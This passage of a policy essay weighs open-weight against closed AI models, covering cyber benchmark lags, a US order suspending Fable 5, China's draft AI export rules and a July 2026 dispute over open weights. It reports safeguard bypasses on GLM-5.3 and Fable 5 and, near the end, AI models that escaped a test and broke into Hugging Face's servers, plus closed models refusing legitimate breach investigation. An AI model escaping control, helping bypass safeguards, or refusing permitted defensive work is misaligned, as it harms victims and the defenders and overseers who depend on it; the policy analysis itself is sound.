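| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cybersecurity benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

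Much of the difference comes from the abilities tested, and results vary even within cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which uses known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The near tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI had already judged that test too easy to separate the best models.

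The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the tests are public, since developers can tune their models to questions that anyone can look up. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

The estimates also use different start and end dates. Raschka's figure grew from 64 days to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model, so the lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next release. He also leaves out closed models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview. All three methods leave out the time a finished model spends in testing before anyone outside the company can use it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often spend months on this testing while Chinese ones keep improving their models, which makes the Chinese companies look closer than they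 are.

Raschka's estimate is the least useful of the three for someone defending a network, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability. AISI's estimate is more relevant, but AISI compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and it warned that the result couldn't predict how soon open models would match the spring's larger jumps. If repairs really took four months, AISI's lower figure would leave no time to spare.

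Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, between four and five months after Project Glasswing began, which gives some idea of how long the project's partners had before similar models arrived. Z.ai, too, first gave its model to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

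Anthropic has an interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, and Barry's estimate is less alarming. Six or seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. So if Barry counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model had not caught up with Mythos Preview overall, even if it could already build complete attacks by itself. Either way, the partners probably had at least four months. Whether that was enough depends on how many flaws they had repaired by then, and the figure of 10,000 counts only flaws found.

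### The power to choose users

While the lag lasts, a few companies decide who may use a capability, what users pay and what they may do with it. This is the main argument that closed release concentrates power. Bostrom had counted protection against monopoly as an argument for openness, and an industry letter made a version of the argument in July 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the argument in terms of ownership. A broadcaster in New Zealand built speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava. Mozilla argues that neither the broadcaster nor the farmers could ever have rented these tools from a large company.

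Glasswing fits the argument well. Anthropic chose the partners, and a test based on how many people an attack could affect favors organisations that are already large. Amazon, Google and Microsoft received the model and also sold access to it through their cloud services. Anthropic set the price and restricted the model to defensive work. These choices may have been reasonable, but a small security firm that disagreed with them could not appeal to anyone or buy an equally capable model elsewhere.

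If open models catch up in four months, defenders have only four months to prepare, but the companies also hold the capability alone for only that long. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would also extend the period in which those companies choose the users. Giving more defenders access, as Anthropic did in June and October, reduces this problem without releasing the weights to everyone, though the company still decides who counts as a defender.

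One reply is that open weights still leave users dependent on large companies, because running the models takes scarce chips. Even compressed to half a byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips are also concentrated in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China.

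This is a good reply to the claim that open weights put everyone on equal terms, but users don't have to own the chips. Several companies can rent out the same open model, so no single company can set its price or exclude a customer everywhere. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a closed model of similar ability. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI cites its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

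The other reply is that a closed provider can detect misuse and stop it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that the tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. But Anthropic thinks that someone will probably find a general way around its safeguards eventually.

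This reply is persuasive about hackers, but it doesn't address the worry about power. A company that can read criminals' requests and close their accounts can do the same to journalists. The choice is partly between the risk from unknown users and the risk from a known company. People who trust Anthropic today may not trust whoever runs it in ten years, and they also have to consider who else can give the company orders.

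### The order of June 12

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived on June 12 and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

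The government and Anthropic explained the order differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Both explanations could be true, since a way around the safeguards would be more worrying if a foreign intelligence service might use it.

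Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. If this is right, the reported technique added almost no risk. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the same doubt in a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and what standard he had applied.

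The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Export law restricts the release of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can distil a model from Fable 5's answers, but under its own earlier rules, potential access to technology alone didn't count as a release. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was necessary.

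The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 became available again the next day.

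By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also made commitments to the government, including earlier access to important new models, advance access to its threat reports, and computing power for official tests. Some of these extended work that Anthropic was already doing. Since the company maintained that the technique had been harmless all along, the commitments may have mattered as much as the filter. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than repairing one filter.

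### Do closed models give states more control?

The June order suggests that a government has more power over a closed model than an open one. A letter to one company took a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. If the government had sent the same letter to a developer that had published its weights, the downloaded copies would have kept working. The government's legal power over open weights would also have been weaker, because American export rules exempt software already in wide circulation.

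Only the government whose laws bind the developer has that control. Allied countries that relied on the two models for cybersecurity lost access to them without having any say, which gives governments like theirs a reason to prefer weights they can keep.

Even the American government doesn't fully control a closed model it depends on. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the government's relationship with Anthropic broke down earlier in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security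 risk.

In June the government relied on Anthropic's ability to cut off users, and in court it treated the company's continuing control over its models as a danger. These positions are consistent, because a state may want companies to be able to restrict everyone's use except its own. An army that ran an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't have to worry about the developer changing or withdrawing it. The developer could still forbid military uses in the licence, as Meta once did with Llama, but it would have to enforce the ban in court because it couldn't switch the model off.

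Someone who wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model can therefore see closed release as an advantage and still object to how the United States used that ability. Anthropic takes roughly this view. It supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to define that power in a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. Without such a law, a closed developer's customers depend on the judgement of both the company and any officials who can stop a model by letter.

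## China's open-weight models and its 2026 export rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, published its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use, change and resell it. Alibaba was already publishing its Qwen models, and by 2026 Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models were among the best available to download. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules that would require companies to get an export licence, usually granted automatically, before publishing their most advanced models.

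### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Liang gave his own reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, six months before R1. He said that keeping a model closed protects a company only until rivals catch up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. In his view, DeepSeek lost little by publishing and attracted talent, because engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He described open source as more cultural than commercial.

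Liang didn't say that DeepSeek owed its models to anyone, so this isn't quite an argument from duty. He was closer to Merton's scientists, who give up control of their findings and get credit for them. Like Sutskever at OpenAI, he also valued openness because it helped with recruitment. But Sutskever expected the sharing to end, while Liang said DeepSeek would not close its models. So far it has acted accordingly. On October 20, 2026 it published DeepInfer, the internal software it uses to run its models, according to Yicai (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese business news site. Openness was easier for DeepSeek because Liang's hedge fund paid for its early work, so the company didn't need to make money quickly.

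Outside analysts mostly offer more practical explanations. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a limited supply makes it hard for a company to both train its next model and serve its customers. If other companies run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer can use more of its own chips for training.

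The developer then loses the fees those users would have paid. Moonshot tries to recover some of them through Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, adds that Moonshot's revenue from its own API has reportedly tripled since the model came out, so the free download may also advertise the paid service.

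Publishing the weights also helps Chinese developers reach foreign users who distrust Chinese servers. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because it wasn't satisfied with the company's answers about users' data. In the same week, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from their own data centres, so a business that wouldn't send its records to DeepSeek could still use the model.

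Keeping prices low is another likely motive. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1, the comparable closed model. Open weights keep prices low because any company with enough chips can offer the same model for less. Low prices hurt American companies that depend on selling access, but they help Alibaba, which earns money when Qwen's users rent its cloud servers. Amazon had the same reason to release Ergo.

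Baidu's behavior suggests that competition matters more than culture, at least for some companies. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in mid-2025, after R1's success, but has kept the more advanced ERNIE 5.0 closed.

Nobody outside these companies can be sure which motive matters most, because most of the motives currently lead to the same decision. They would lead to different decisions if circumstances changed. For example, a company that publishes because it is short of chips would probably publish less once it had enough, but one that publishes because foreigners distrust its servers would probably continue.

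### How many people use them

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Qwen overtook Llama that autumn as the most downloaded family of language models. Webster and others at Stanford reported in December 2025 that derivatives of Chinese models made up more than 60% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September.

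Download counts exaggerate use, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly and many people who download a model barely try it. Chinese models' share of actual traffic is more modest. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of its traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers who compare models, so the share among ordinary businesses was probably lower.

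These figures are about a year old, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since. But they show that many people outside China had built on Chinese models before Beijing proposed any limits.

### Xi Jinping's two commitments

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping set out four views on the international development of AI. In the first, he called for openness and common benefit, saying that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners concluded that China had committed itself to open weights regardless of the risks.

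Webster thinks they misread the speech. Xi's second view called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development and security for years. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. The phrase about open source had already appeared in a 2017 government plan for AI, before the weights of large language models were a policy concern.

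China's government could have stopped any of the big releases, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to organise on, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on Chinese targets is a more plausible reason.

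China also presents its models as help for poorer countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, now headquartered in Shanghai. The government promises to help developing countries build their own AI, which sounds like a duty to share but is also a way to gain diplomatic support. Under the October proposal, exports of technology for joint work between the organisation's members would get extra support that non-members wouldn't receive.

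### What governments want from open weights

A government that wants "sovereign" AI usually wants to be able to run important services without another country's permission. Open weights protect it from losing a model overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026, and a small country can afford them. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, has built versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so it can carry on with the others if one of those companies stops publishing.

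In 2025 Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept the model's weights despite American objections, but the system also needed chips, and combining the model with Huawei's chips created the diplomatic problem. Sharma notes that many African projects described as sovereign depend heavily on American cloud companies.

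### Can a free model make its users dependent?

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, argues that China is repeating what it did with telephone networks. Chinese state banks lent poorer countries money to buy equipment from Huawei and ZTE on terms no ordinary company could match. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network with ZTE. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so reliant on one supplier that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

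Removing such equipment is also expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. Sharma argues that Huawei's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to, and notes that no case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage has been publicly confirmed.

The comparison fails for the weights themselves, as Sharma accepts. Anyone can copy a weight file and keep it for ever, which a telephone company can't do with a Huawei switch. The table compares a ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines with one that uses the same model through the developer's service.

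| Could the developer... | Downloaded weights, own machines | Developer's online service |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the current model? | No | Yes |
| Read the ministry's requests? | No | Yes |
| Change the model without asking? | No | Yes |
| Keep back the next version? | Yes | Yes |
| Make money from its support, cloud or chips? | Only if the ministry buys them | Yes |

The ministry can also alter the downloaded model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions DeepSeek's version avoided. A hidden flaw is harder to deal with, so the ministry still has to trust the developer to some extent.

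Sharma mainly argues that users come to depend on the next release, which they don't yet have. A two-year-old model is of little use to a ministry whose neighbours have far better ones. Alibaba and other Chinese developers could also gain from the skills, products and hardware that develop around their models. Engineers learn the tools for one family of models, and companies fine-tune those models for their own products. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model with a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers could run DeepSeek's latest model on the day it came out. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan.

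How much power this gives a developer depends on what it would cost users to leave. In a hypothetical example, a ministry would have to spend $3 million to move its services from Alibaba's Qwen to another company's model. If Alibaba began charging for new versions and an equally good free model existed, Alibaba could charge up to $3 million before switching would save the ministry money. If the best free alternative were worse by an amount the ministry valued at $5 million, Alibaba could charge up to $8 million.

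The first figure is probably small at present. Sharma reports that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, and calls the current dependence shallow. Developers switched easily from Llama to Chinese models, which supports this view.

The second figure is more worrying, because it depends on whether anyone else publishes good models. Several Chinese companies do, so Alibaba alone couldn't exploit its users for long. But competition between Chinese companies doesn't protect foreign users from a rule from Beijing that applies to all of them. Meta's return to open weights in the second half of 2026 therefore reduces foreign users' dependence on China even if they never use Meta's models, because they could switch to them.

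Free weights can create dependence on future versions, but much less than a telephone network does, and only while alternatives are poor. Sharma recommends that the United States compete for these users with good open models, affordable computing and finance. That advice makes sense even if her forecast is too pessimistic. She was writing in September, when Beijing was reportedly already considering controls on its companies' best weights.

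### The draft list of October 16, 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) explains that exporters may not sell a banned technology abroad and need a licence for a restricted one. They can export any other technology without a licence, but they must register the contract.

In Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The proposal would ban 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The public could comment until November 15.

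The ministry's spokesperson explained the exemptions in a long set of answers published by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), the state broadcaster. Combined with the list itself, they give roughly this scheme:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data"; high-performing agents meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
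| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data"; the core technology of the largest or best models; AI that helps find software flaws; the most capable agents |
| Automatic licence | Publishing AI technology as open source; running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| Not covered | Technology already public; use through an API, app or website; small versions that run on a user's own device |

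Chinese data law distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data". Rong (荣, 2026), writing in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, describes the other tests for models. A large model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model had at least two trillion parameters, or its abilities ranked among the world's top ten. The first threshold is the same as in California's SB 1047.

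Rong applies these tests to four existing models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The export rules would still not cover the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because their weights are already public, but they would cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu never published it.

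The ranking test is unusual because a model can pass or fail it without changing. A model ranked eleventh could become restricted if a better one disappeared from the ranking, and one ranked tenth could soon drop out of the top ten as others improve. Companies would also need to know whose ranking counts, since testers often disagree. But the rule keeps up with progress, unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, and the ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

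The cybersecurity items are harder to apply because hacking draws on ordinary programming. If officials count every model that programs well as technology for finding software flaws, they will restrict almost every strong model, but if they count only specialised tools, the rule won't cover the general models that worry defenders most.

### Why online access is left out

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone in Brazil who sends questions to a model in Beijing gets answers, not the model itself. But if a Brazilian bank installs an unpublished restricted model on its own servers, it gets the technology, so the developer would need a licence.

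This fits the usual meaning of "export" better than the American order on Claude Fable 5 did, and it lets Chinese companies keep earning money abroad. It would do little to stop a foreign criminal from using a Chinese model through an API for hacking, though the developer could close the account.

The treatment of open source makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. A company would need an ordinary licence to give an unpublished model to one foreign bank, but would get an automatic licence to release it to everybody. The spokesperson said that automatic licences are approved almost as soon as a company applies, and that they are meant to support open-source development. China gains users and influence from a public release, whereas a private transfer might give a valuable secret to a foreign competitor.

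The published reasons for the rules include both safety and economic interests. The ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor of international business in Beijing, who also wants to protect China's economic interests and stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technology. Webster had guessed in August that cyberattacks might push Beijing toward control, and the ministry's first example of a danger was AI that writes malicious code. But the rules make publication easier than a private sale, which officials would have little reason to do if hacking were their only worry.

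### The registration rule

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on October 16, without waiting for the final catalogue. They must register before they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The rule also covers exports that were already under way.

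The clause on foreign owners is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore in summer 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy the company for $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong thinks the case did much to shape the new controls. Under the new rule, a company would have to notify the ministry before such a sale.

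On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could carry on "as usual".

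The announcement tells exporters to register and doesn't mention any approval, so several reports overstated what happened when they said the two companies had won approval. Both companies finished within six days, which is mildly reassuring. But their experience is a poor guide to how officials would treat a small company or a much more dangerous model, because both companies are well known and the account that reported on them was state-linked and wanted to calm foreign customers.

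Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Its weights became available in early November, while the registration rule was in force, and it was still the strongest open-weight model a month later. The rule therefore didn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a leading open-weight model.

### Reversal, or a condition made explicit?

Beijing had considered going further than the October draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks covered open and closed models, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

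Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* traces China's export controls on AI to August 28, 2020, when the government added technology for personalised recommendations to its restricted list. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, three weeks after President Trump had ordered a ban on dealings with the app's owner, ByteDance. The Chinese state was therefore prepared to hold back AI technology when it had a reason, well before it praised open models.

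The October draft is still a change from the 2020 controls, which weren't aimed at publishing language models, and an unused power is weak evidence of a government's policy. Until October a company could publish its best model without asking first, unless officials intervened. Under the draft it would have to apply, even if officials almost always agreed. The government would then have a regular opportunity to refuse, and it could turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one with far less effort than creating a new system.

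The draft therefore leaves China's support for open weights in place, but shows that it is conditional. Bostrom's objection to developers who can switch to closed release whenever they like also applies to governments. Foreign users can keep the models they have downloaded, but they can't be sure of getting future ones. A delayed or refused licence for a major release would be the clearest sign that China was withdrawing its support.

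## The July 2026 dispute over restricting open weights in the United States

The dispute over whether to keep Chinese models out of the United States began in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Within two weeks, American officials had discussed a ban, most of the country's large AI companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights, and Anthropic, which hadn't signed, had published a reply. Months later, the Chinese government proposed rules on letting Chinese models leave the country.

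### Two weeks in July

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models, though British and American evaluators found it much worse at cyberattacks than the best closed models.

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who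 worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived these ideas, and some officials who had resisted them had since left. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day.

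On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and Amazon soon signed it. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted his reply on July 27.

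The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, whose sources said officials had debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, the administration moved away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive.

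In August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework does not restrict open models after their release or resolve the question of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones, and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training.

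Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make any difference. The dates support him, because the June export order left the public less than three weeks to use Fable 5 before Moonshot launched K3. That might be long enough to collect examples for a last round of training, but it leaves little time to train on them.

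The dates do not rule out the broader charge, because Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models or those of other American companies. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's systems.

The chip charge also depends on details that Kratsios didn't give. If Moonshot rented the chips in Thailand over the internet, it may not have broken the rules in force at the time. Republican congressman Michael Lawler had proposed a law on remote access because he thought the existing controls covered only physical exports.

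Even if both accusations are true, they concern how Moonshot made the model, not its decision to publish it. Building a closed model from stolen outputs would wrong Anthropic just as much. The administration drew this distinction when Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation in the same post.

### The letter and the reply

The letter's signatories argued against banning open weights, and Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply that his company had never advocated a ban. He also said he agreed with much of the letter.

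| Subject | The signatories | Amodei | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry, which lowers prices and spreads the gains | Agrees, at least for some uses | Strategic |
| Customer control | Organisations can keep their data, adapt models and avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees | Mostly strategic |
| Outside scrutiny | More people can find flaws and develop safeguards | Doubts that safeguards necessarily become easier to develop | Strategic |
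| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers | Strategic |
| Distillation | It is usually legitimate, and targeted laws should deal with unlawful extraction | Agrees on targeted measures, but wants a crackdown on large-scale operations | Normative for the signatories, mainly strategic for Amodei |

The passage on customer control comes closest to Stallman's argument that nobody should have power over another person through software. But the signatories don't claim that users have a right to the weights. They describe what businesses gain and how this would strengthen "American sovereignty and prosperity", so they would have few arguments left if open weights turned out to harm American businesses. The letter also contains no free-speech argument, although a company fighting a ban in court would probably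 make one.

The signatories treat distillation partly as a question of fairness. They place it in a long tradition of learning from other people's technology, which they distinguish from misappropriation. Amodei is more concerned with its effect, so his objection would remain even if distillation were legal. He argues that it needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and so lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier despite a shortage of chips.

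OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without changing what they publish. It asks the government not to restrict open weights and doesn't ask any company to release its own.

The main disagreement is about when developers and governments should gather evidence of danger. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Under this approach, as under NTIA's plan to wait for evidence, the proof may come only after release. Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Kapoor and colleagues disagreed with Seger and colleagues over the same point in 2024. But the signatories also endorse evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so some might accept tests before release if the capability threshold were high enough.

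### Can outsiders make an open model safer?

The letter compares AI models with open-source software, which runs much of the internet. When a volunteer finds a flaw in that software, its maintainers can usually correct the faulty lines and send everyone an update. Nobody can find a language model's flaws by reading its weights the way a programmer reads code, and users don't have to install a corrected version.

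Outsiders have still learned a good deal by testing open models. CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites this as a reason for distrust. CrowdStrike's test is also an example of the scrutiny the signatories have in mind, because users can avoid a danger once they know about it.

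But the discovery doesn't repair the copies already in use. The argument from scrutiny is therefore stronger for honest users, who can change models or add protections, than for the victims of dishonest ones, because a criminal who learns that a copy's safeguard has been removed has no reason to restore it.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

The best evidence for the signatories' view of defence was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the day Moonshot launched K3. It described a break-in in which an attacker's AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend.

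Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events to examine. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face post naming Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. The investigators then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

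The attackers turned out to be models from OpenAI, a closed developer, that had escaped from a test. Investigators had used a Chinese open-weight model to help explain the breach. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have denied them that tool without preventing the attack.

Hugging Face had difficulty because safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but a closed provider can exempt people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for this. An exemption only helps if the company gets it before an emergency, and some professionals still find the ordinary models too restrictive. SC Media quotes one who kept using an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate work. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety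 measures on hosted models".

Attackers use open models too. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, citing public reports, describe the attacker's main tool as a Chinese open-source security-testing program powered by a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear whether the attacker would have failed with a different model, so we can't estimate the marginal risk from this case.

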